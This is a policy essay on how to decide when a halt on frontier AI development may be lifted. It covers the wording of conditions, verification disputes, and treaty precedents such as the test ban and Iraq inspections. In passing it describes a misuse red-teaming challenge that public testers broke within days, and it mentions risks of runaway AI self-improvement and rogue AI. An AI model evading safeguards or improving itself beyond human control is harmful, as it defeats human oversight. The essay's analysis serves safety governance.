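# Resuming AI Development After a Halt: Settling Disputes over Whether the Safety Conditions Are Met

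## What a "resume when safe" clause is and why its fulfilment would be disputed

A "resume when safe" clause is a provision in an agreement to stop or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It allows development to resume once it can proceed safely. The halt is the agreed stop or limit, and the resumption condition is whatever must be true before the parties relax or end it. Efforts towards an international agreement of this kind are at an early stage, but researchers have drafted one as a treaty, tens of thousands of people have signed a public call for a prohibition, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to argue for slower development. Most of this work concerns the halt. Far less of it concerns how anyone would establish that the resumption condition has been met, or what would happen if governments disagreed about whether it had.

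The halts discussed here apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They often take the form of a compute threshold, a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The draft was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the level above which the draft prohibits training.

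Such a ceiling does not by itself stop AI from becoming more capable. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued for four years, a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes roughly 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computation. The trend also means that a limit fixed at signing can turn out too loose as easily as too strict.

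Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which must be met before the limit is raised, from a "termination condition", which must be met before the agreement ends for good. Termination is the extreme case of relaxation, since a high enough limit restricts nobody, and Finke expects a series of gradual increases. The distinction matters because after a modest increase the inspectors and monitoring are still in place, and the parties can lower the limit again. After termination they would have to renegotiate all of this, perhaps with a dangerous system already running. Evidence that justifies a tenfold increase may therefore fall well short of justifying termination.

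### The conditions on offer

The best-known resumption condition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" as well as a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. The early signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement defines neither phrase, so it is unclear which scientists count, how many may dissent before a consensus stops being broad, or whether public buy-in means an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament,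 and in which countries. Such vagueness is hardly a defect in a public appeal, because it lets people sign who would disagree about the details, but parties to a treaty with the same wording would discover their disagreement only later.

Scher and colleagues set out to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice, and they go further. The conditions for lifting restrictions "may include", in their account:

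- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical stability, but the "exact details remain open to debate". The list is in the explanatory text, while the draft's article on duration makes the agreement unlimited in time and contains no lifting condition.

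The 2026 calls from inside the industry are more about pace than a full stop, but they have the same gap. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. Their request did not cover when to start or stop using them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the collective action problem behind the request, which is that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no single company can risk slowing down alone.

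By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said, within days of one another, that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" and defined it as giving companies "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published the same month called for the labs to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. These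 conditions depend on the words "sufficient", "adequate" and "demonstrably", and nobody has said how to measure them.

A wait of fixed length avoids the difficulty because nobody can dispute when it is over, but it ends on schedule whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), at the end of November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for legislation.

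### What earlier treaties offer as a model

Drafters looking for a better formula will find little help in the most obvious existing treaties. Finke examined the closing provisions of nine agreements. Six concern weapons: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Three are environmental: the Paris Agreement, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol. None states criteria for ending the treaty once its goal has been reached. They mainly regulate how a state can withdraw before then.

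START, for instance, ran for 15 years with the possibility of a five-year extension, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922, a party could end the arrangement after about 14 years on two years' notice, without giving a reason. The Paris Agreement allows a state to give notice three years after entry into force and to leave a year later. These provisions set out how a government can leave a treaty, but not how a group of governments can determine whether they have achieved the treaty's purpose.

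The finding deserves some caution because Finke's sample is small and leans towards weapons. It is unsurprising that a ban on biological weapons lacks a "mission accomplished" clause, since nobody writing one expects those weapons to become safe to build. Most proposed limits on AI, by contrast, are meant to end, because their supporters eventually want the benefits of the technology. The international suspensions of commercial whaling and the ivory trade, both outside the sample, are closer comparisons because the parties had to consider when the activity could resume. For AI, Finke advises postponing the problem by having a new organisation propose the conditions during the first five years of the halt.

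### Four things to disagree about

However the clause is worded, the parties will have reasons to dispute whether its condition has been met. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards satisfying the condition regardless of its intent, and warns that other actors may spend resources on keeping the halt in place after development has become safe. The dispute could also escalate to force. If one state resumes because it believes the condition holds, a state that disagrees will see this as a breach of the agreement. The MIRI draft permits "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of its terms, including, as a last resort, sabotage by cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware.

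Part of the disagreement would be over the facts. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to a later Amodei essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Such positions differ largely over whether AI can do the alignment research itself. If it can, a short halt may be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones carry more of the risk that the research is meant to remove. Experiments could in principle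 narrow this disagreement.

Parties who agreed on every experimental result could still disagree about what the condition means. MIRI's condition, for example, refers to an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If the methods worked on every model that the halt allows, one government might say that this evidence establishes their efficacy, even though it comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Another might reply that nobody has tried the methods on a superintelligence. That will remain true for as long as the agreement forbids building one, so on this reading the condition could never be met. More tests on the weaker systems would not show which reading the drafters intended.

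Governments may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against far less likely and far smaller disasters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that risk can never fall to zero but that the right choices can make it "very small", and he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits it would forgo. There is a wide range between zero and 10%, and governments could disagree about where to set the threshold even if they agreed on the facts. Let C be the loss from keeping the halt for one more year, L the loss from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which another year of safety work lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if d × L is greater than C, that is, if d is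 greater than C/L. Suppose every government puts d at one percentage point. A government that considers the catastrophe a thousand times worse than a year's delay needs only a tenth of a point to justify waiting, so it votes to hold. A government that considers it fifty times worse needs two points, so it votes to resume. The first will accuse the second of a mistaken resumption, a relaxation while development is still unsafe, and the second will accuse the first of a mistaken hold, in which the halt outlasts the danger.

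The last dispute is over who may decide. A person can accept that the models are safe and still deny that the company selling them was entitled to say so. At the end of September 2026, technology leaders met President Trump at the White House over an accord on superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei adds that the accord advocated placing outside evaluators inside the companies, but reporting on a company does not give evaluators the power to stop it. The MIRI draft gives that power to the United States and China, while the Statement on Superintelligence makes the decision depend on scientists and the public.

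These disputes call for different remedies, and a clause that treats them all as technical will fail to settle some of them. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the likelihood of catastrophe with and without the halt, for example over 25 years. Governments might reject its answer even if they trusted its science, because they may give mass unemployment more or less weight than rogue AI systems, or be more or less cautious than the experts. A government that finds the remaining risk intolerable also has an incentive to say that the evidence is weak, because that sounds more respectable than admitting to a different tolerance for risk.

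### From condition to exit

A workable clause has to take such disagreements through a series of steps. The first is a condition. Suppose, for example, that the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties may raise it to 10²⁵ once developers can reliably keep models of that size under human control. The next step is evidence on whether the condition is met, such as test results, inspection reports and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

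Before the verdict, the parties also need to agree on a default, the rule for what happens if nobody decides anything, and a burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. These rules determine which side has to do the persuading. If the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ until the parties agree to raise it, those who want to resume must win the argument, and a government can prolong the halt by stalling. If the ceiling rises automatically after five years, those who want to keep it in place must win the argument, and a government that stalls helps those who want to resume.

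A technical body of experts or inspectors then concludes whether the condition holds, which is called a finding. The finding has no legal effect until someone, usually a governing council of states, acts on it, and that act is called the decision. Under consensus, any member can block a proposal by objecting. A veto lets a particular member stop something that the rest of the council or the technical body has approved. The MIRI draft uses both consensus and vetoes, and its council initially includes only the United States and China.

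Some party will think the decision is wrong, and the clause may let that party have it reviewed. One form of review is arbitration, in which the parties agree in advance to accept the ruling of one or more neutral people, whom they usually choose themselves. An arbitrator is well placed to decide what "reliably" means in the condition, but it is much less obvious that a small panel of lawyers should decide how large a risk of catastrophe humanity ought to accept.

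If the decision to relax the halt is upheld on review, the ceiling rises, and the agreement either continues at the new level or, after enough increases, ends. If the larger models then prove harder to control than the evidence suggested, the parties need a way to reinstate the halt, ideally faster than they lifted it. A government that has lost at every stage of the dispute may prefer to leave the agreement. The MIRI draft allows this with 12 months' notice, but during that period the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them, so that it cannot use withdrawal to resume development on its own.

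## How the condition is worded

Finke distinguishes between the accuracy and the verifiability of a condition. An accurate condition, such as "when it is safe", tracks the real level of risk even when companies or governments try to game it. A verifiable condition, such as a fixed date, leaves no doubt about when it is met, which requires a clear definition and evidence that all parties trust. Finke thinks more of one usually means less of the other, because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to determine unambiguously.

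Environmental negotiators have faced this choice for decades. The whaling moratorium came with a promise of a scientific assessment, and the ivory sales depended on a checklist. Three less familiar clauses, on driftnets, geoengineering and Arctic fishing, assign the judgement about safety in different ways.

### Three environmental clauses

Driftnets hang in the open sea and entangle whatever swims into them. By 1989 more than a thousand vessels were using large driftnets on the high seas, some over 48 kilometres long. The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989) recommended moratoria by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid its moratorium, or have it lifted, if states took effective conservation measures to prevent "unacceptable impact", based on "statistically sound analysis to be jointly made by concerned parties". The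 Assembly did not say how much impact was unacceptable, or what should happen if the parties analysed the same data and disagreed.

Scientists jointly reviewed North Pacific drift-net data at a meeting in Sidney, Canada, in June 1991, and a symposium in Tokyo discussed the data that November. A month later, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991) called for a global moratorium by the end of 1992, with no condition under which it could be lifted. The Assembly noted that "some members" had reviewed the data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact" on conservation. It added that the evidence had not shown that the impact could be "fully prevented".

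The standard had changed from preventing unacceptable impact, which allows some impact, to preventing it fully, and a review by some members had replaced a joint conclusion. A fishing state could fairly complain that the Assembly had set one test and applied another. But the Assembly had received reports that driftnet fishing was expanding in defiance of its earlier resolutions. Nobody had to rule on whether a region met the 1989 condition, because the Assembly in effect replaced it. The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing, unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (1998) still reaffirmed the 1991 moratorium. A government asked to accept an AI halt would want to know whether the other parties could change the conditions for ending it in the same way.

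The 2010 decision on geoengineering, meaning large-scale technical intervention in the climate, is vaguer still. Under the wording given in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and they have given the risks "appropriate consideration". The decision exempts "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting. The parties did not define "adequate", "appropriate" or "small", or say who would judge when the science had become adequate. Even their definition of geoengineering was meant to serve only until they could develop a more precise one.

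The sentence is also ambiguous about whether one condition or all of them must be met. It applies "in the absence of" effective global regulation, and until there is adequate science. Read literally, either regulation or science would be enough to end the restriction. ETC Group (2010), a campaign organisation that opposes geoengineering, reads the text as a prohibition until all the conditions hold. Only the literal reading would let a government proceed with adequate science but no effective global regulation.

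The known disagreements concern what the parties adopted more than whether its condition holds. The parties only "invite" governments to consider the text as guidance. Many people call it a moratorium, though ETC Group acknowledges that the word does not appear in it. The chair of the negotiations called the result "a highly delicate compromise", according to Third World Network, and some delegations thought its definition of geoengineering too narrow because it left out carbon capture and storage. In 2012 the parties noted that no single geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and invited governments to report what they had done to apply the 2010 text. Requests in 2013 and 2015 produced submissions from five countries: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. The parties reaffirmed the text in 2024, according to ETC Group (2024).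 The text's vagueness has been tolerable partly because no institution has to apply it.

The Central Arctic Ocean agreement has the most carefully drafted clause of the three. Until recently, ice made fishing in these waters impossible. As it retreated, nine states and the European Union agreed in 2018 to keep commercial fleets out for the time being. Under the treaty text, in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, a party may authorise commercial fishing only under conservation measures adopted by a regional fisheries management organisation, or under interim measures that the parties themselves establish. This differs from the usual paraphrase, found in Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, that there will be no commercial fishing until adequate scientific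 information is available.

Science enters at an earlier step. The parties run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider, among other things, whether the fish "would support a sustainable commercial fishery". On that basis they decide whether to start negotiating a new fisheries organisation. The treaty does not specify how many fish this would take or how certain the scientists must be, but this judgement only opens negotiations. A captain can find out whether fishing is legal by checking whether conservation measures exist, which is much easier than assessing the fish. The drafters thus put the accurate test and the verifiable one at different points in the process.

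The arrangement has weaknesses. Decisions of substance need consensus, so a single party can keep the fishery closed by blocking new measures for as long as the agreement lasts. The agreement entered into force in June 2021 for an initial 16 years and then continues in five-year periods unless a party objects, so a single objection could end it in 2037. There may also be a way round the consensus rule. The agreement allows for measures from organisations that "have been or may be established", and the preamble notes that the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area. On the wording alone, that commission could apparently open its part to fishing without every Arctic party's consent. An AI clause that made resumption depend on approval by "a competent regulator" would raise a similar dispute over which regulator counts.

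The Arctic clause has probably had little opportunity to cause a dispute. The agreement's preamble records the parties' belief that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there in the near future, so nobody was losing much by waiting. Companies and governments under an AI halt would believe they were losing a great deal by waiting.

Both the Arctic and the geoengineering clauses allow limited research during the halt. A party to the Arctic agreement may authorise exploratory fishing if it lets the others comment first, monitors the fishing and reports the results. Without such an exception, a halt can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to end it.

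### Seven types of condition for AI

Finke sorts the possible conditions for an AI agreement into seven types and grades each on accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty (how far a state can still act on its own assessment) and precedent (how well that type of condition has worked in earlier agreements). The grades are his own qualitative judgements.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
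|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference to a later specification | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

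An agreement that sets no condition for ending can still end, because treaty law lets the parties terminate any treaty by unanimous consent. The operative text of the MIRI draft sets no condition. Finke's table grades this type of agreement medium for precedent, although his text calls the precedent low. Under a time limit, a conference would vote at the end on whether to extend the halt. Finke mainly worries that developers who expect no extension will spend the final months preparing to race. An "extraordinary events" clause lets an individual state leave when its circumstances change. It scores low on both accuracy and verifiability, so the trade-off between the two is only a tendency.

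"Preparedness" covers safety research as well as society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. It is the only type of condition with a high grade for accuracy, which Finke ranks as the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Although the ranking favors preparedness, Finke recommends that the parties specify the conditions later, because nobody yet knows how to write a good preparedness condition. The eventual conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

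One of Finke's own examples is a hard test for the grades. In an experiment on preventing misuse, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. Within five days of the challenge opening to the public, several people had found strategies that worked on all ten.

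Suppose an agreement had allowed the training ceiling to rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP once a system survived 3,000 hours of testing without anyone succeeding on all ten cases. Everyone could have verified that the condition was met, and within a week everyone would have known that it was misleading. Testing of that length is small compared with ordinary use. A million people who each spend one minute with a system use it for more than 16,000 hours in total. Drafters could instead require that the system "reliably prevents catastrophic misuse", which is closer to what they want, but the parties would then argue about whether the 3,000 hours proved it. The broad wording earns the high grade for accuracy, but even the medium grade for verifiability depends on something closer to the narrow wording, so a single treaty sentence is unlikely to earn both.

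The other types do no better in this example. A time limit that expired between the private test and the public challenge would have raised the ceiling just before the bad news, so its low grade for accuracy seems right. With no condition, raising the ceiling would require unanimous consent. That would protect the parties from the misleading test, but one reluctant government could prolong the halt even if a later system really did prevent misuse.

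A condition based on the absence of incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, but medium seems fairer. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a condition of "no incidents" could not realistically be met. A condition of "no serious incidents caused by AI" would require someone to judge each incident's seriousness and cause, and Finke notes that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents on purpose. The condition's accuracy is doubtful too, because a lack of incidents among the systems that the halt permits may be weak evidence about larger ones.

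How easily a global AI project can be verified also depends on the wording. Anyone can check whether governments have founded one. But the MIRI version requires a project that "proceeds with due caution", and governments could argue about due caution for as long as they could about safety. If the condition also required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the halt in force by refusing to join.

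### Conditions tied to model evaluations

Passing an evaluation is a more concrete condition than "preparedness", because a model either passes a given test or does not. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett used this idea in an early proposal called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume after analysing the danger, taking adequate precautions and reaching certain safety thresholds. A failed test clearly marks the start of the pause, but someone must still judge what is adequate before it can end.

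*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same ceiling as the later MIRI draft but includes a condition for lifting it in the treaty text. A new international agency may lift the ceiling if it acquires "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to refer to the agency. If so, the evidence would concern what a cautious public laboratory could do, but lifting the ceiling would also free companies that might be less careful. It is also unclear who would make the final decision, because one article has the member states review the ceiling every year and another makes the agency responsible for adjusting it.

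The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce extinction risks, proposes the reverse condition. Under the conditional treaty that Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors drew up for it, development above a compute threshold may continue under strict oversight, including audits of models, information security and corporate governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were "unacceptable". Governments might find this easier to sign because they would not have to stop development immediately. To start or end a pause, they would still need to agree on the meaning of "unacceptable", a word the General Assembly left undefined for driftnets.

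Stating the condition as a number would help. The Observatory cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that the chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below one in 10,000 per year. An AI treaty could adopt a similar figure, and developers could try to show in a safety case that they had met it. But the figure is only as good as the method for estimating the risk. Lifland thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, contested judgement calls about whether to block a model are practically unavoidable.

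### A fixed wait and a self-judged pause

People who want a slowdown are already divided over this trade-off. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland sees more promise in capping the computation that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors could measure that computation, whereas someone would have to judge whether an improvement in safety "corresponds" to an increase in capability.

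Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones, and the condition for ending it is almost entirely the passage of time. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, and it would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could extend it substantially, but otherwise it would end without anyone having to prove anything.

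The arguments would move to the beginning of the wait, when a company could deny that its new model was significantly more capable than the last, or that a particular use enhanced future models. Amodei himself describes such uses as a spectrum that begins with mundane work such as writing code to filter data. The proposal's effect depends on which models and uses it covers. Lifland's group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, but it generously assumes the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If companies could exempt small improvements, they would have a reason to advance in small steps, and the delay would presumably be shorter.

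Even a wait that everyone observes may be too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six of the company's voluntary 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. His number of generations is a guess, but even twice as many would gain less than six months. He thinks the company should stop altogether.

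Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models has the opposite kind of condition. The company will hold them back until it has improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these fell short of "the standard that we believe more capable models require". The condition concerns an actual danger and has no expiry date. But Anthropic sets the standard, tests the classifiers against it and decides when to release, and it loses revenue while it waits. Amodei's statement does not include a figure that outsiders could check. Outside evaluators, including the research group METR, now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", so they may be able to form an independent view.

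Anthropic's separate delay in training its next model combines the two methods. It lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The minimum guarantees some time for safety work, and the option to extend allows for that time being too short. Governments could copy this structure, but "we" is harder to define in a treaty between the United States and China than in a company, so the drafters would have to specify who must be satisfied.

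## What evidence can establish

Parties can disagree about whether a condition has been met even when it is stated as a number. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. By the 1980s the American government was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, which the Soviet Union denied.

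### A limit of 150 kilotons

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. A monitoring country has to detect the waves, identify their source as an explosion and estimate its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two steps are easy, according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, but the third was "remarkably contentious". American seismologists measured the size of the waves at distant stations and converted it into a magnitude, m. They then related magnitude to yield with a formula of this form:

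m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). Because a is in the exponent, a small error in a produces a large error in the yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains where the error came from. The explosions of known yield were American and French, and seismologists had calibrated the formula for the Nevada test site. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the energy well. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield.

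Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 5.9. Seismologists have used constants of roughly b = 0.75, with a = 4.05 for Nevada and a = 4.45 for Kazakhstan. The table also includes a correction half as large.

| Correction for the site | Value of a | Estimated yield | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 293 kilotons | Almost twice the limit |
| 0.2 | 4.25 | 158 kilotons | Slightly above |
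| 0.4 | 4.45 | 86 kilotons | Far below |

Two governments could thus agree on the seismogram, the formula and the limit, and still reach opposite verdicts. In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the site correction in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that the correction made tests of apparently 300 kilotons compliant. It also treats as suspicious the fact that most of the apparent violations came from one area, Shagan River in Eastern Kazakhstan. But a wrong constant for that area would produce the same pattern. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failure to account properly for the differences between the sites had led to incorrect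 claims of Soviet cheating. The complaint about motives is harder to answer with geology, because a correction that is made after the measurements and turns a breach into compliance will look like an excuse even when it is right.

Even with the right constants, an estimate of a test's yield is a range, whose width seismologists describe by a factor of uncertainty. If the factor is two, a reading of 150 kilotons means the true yield lies between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose central estimates could exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests had estimates above the limit when measured by the same methods. Neither result proves cheating, because roughly half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it.

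Random error of this kind does little to help a country cheat. If a country ran five tests at 200 kilotons, and the uncertainty were a factor of two, each test would have about a one-in-five chance of being measured below 150 kilotons. The chance that all five would be is about one in 2,500. Random error also shrinks when seismologists combine independent methods. Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But an error in the site constant pushes every reading in the same direction, so more readings do not reduce it.

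To address this problem, the treaty's protocol required the two sides to exchange geological data and data on two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, a doubt the exchange might have reduced. Many experts questioned the value of the exchange anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

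The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 provided such a check. In August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans used CORRTEX, a method that the Reagan administration had been promoting as an alternative to seismology. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the surrounding rock. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on how seismic waves travel to a distant seismometer. Seismologists also recorded the Soviet explosion from afar, and in 1989 Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström found that the seismic and on-site estimates agreed closely.

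The two governments then negotiated a new protocol with both kinds of measurement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

A compute ceiling could lead to a similar dispute. Suppose inspectors know that a company ran 400 chips for 60 days and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, but real training runs use only part of a chip's capacity. The run would be under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations if it used 40% of that capacity, but over it at 60%. The parties should agree on how to measure that percentage before any of them has a result to defend.

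### Proving an absence

Conditions for resuming AI development will often require that something is absent, such as a secret training project or a dangerous tendency in a model. Absence is harder to establish than what was disputed under the test ban, where the parties at least knew that there had been an explosion. Weapons inspectors in Iraq also had to determine whether something was absent.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. Inspectors could certify what they had seen, including the destruction of large chemical stocks under their supervision. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons on its own in the summer of 1991, and its records were incomplete. It had also denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons.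 The inspectors therefore tried to account for the weapons by comparing everything Iraq had made or imported with everything it had used, destroyed or surrendered.

An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. The bombs might have been hidden, or the records might have been wrong. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council in February 2003 that they had found no banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that many items remained unaccounted for, and that one should neither assume they existed nor exclude the possibility. Governments could therefore cite the inspectors' findings to argue either for war or for more inspections. After the invasion, an American-led survey group found no stockpiles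 and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

The nuclear inspectors could reach a firmer conclusion. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes large plants and leaves traces, whereas a few barrels of anthrax could be hidden in a garage. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would face both situations. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, but a copy of a finished model fits on a few disks.

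The IAEA had already learned how much a search can miss. Before 1991 its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the agency checks that none has gone missing, which does little to reveal material the state never declared. In 1997 the agency's board therefore approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They let inspectors into more places at short notice and allow them to wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

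For a state with both agreements in force, the agency compares the declarations with its own inspections, satellite images and trade information, and follows up on inconsistencies. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, it concludes that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion. If a state has only the standard agreement, the agency's conclusion covers only declared material. Japan's protocol entered into force in December 1999, and the agency first drew the broader conclusion for it in 2004. The agency reconsiders the conclusion every year.

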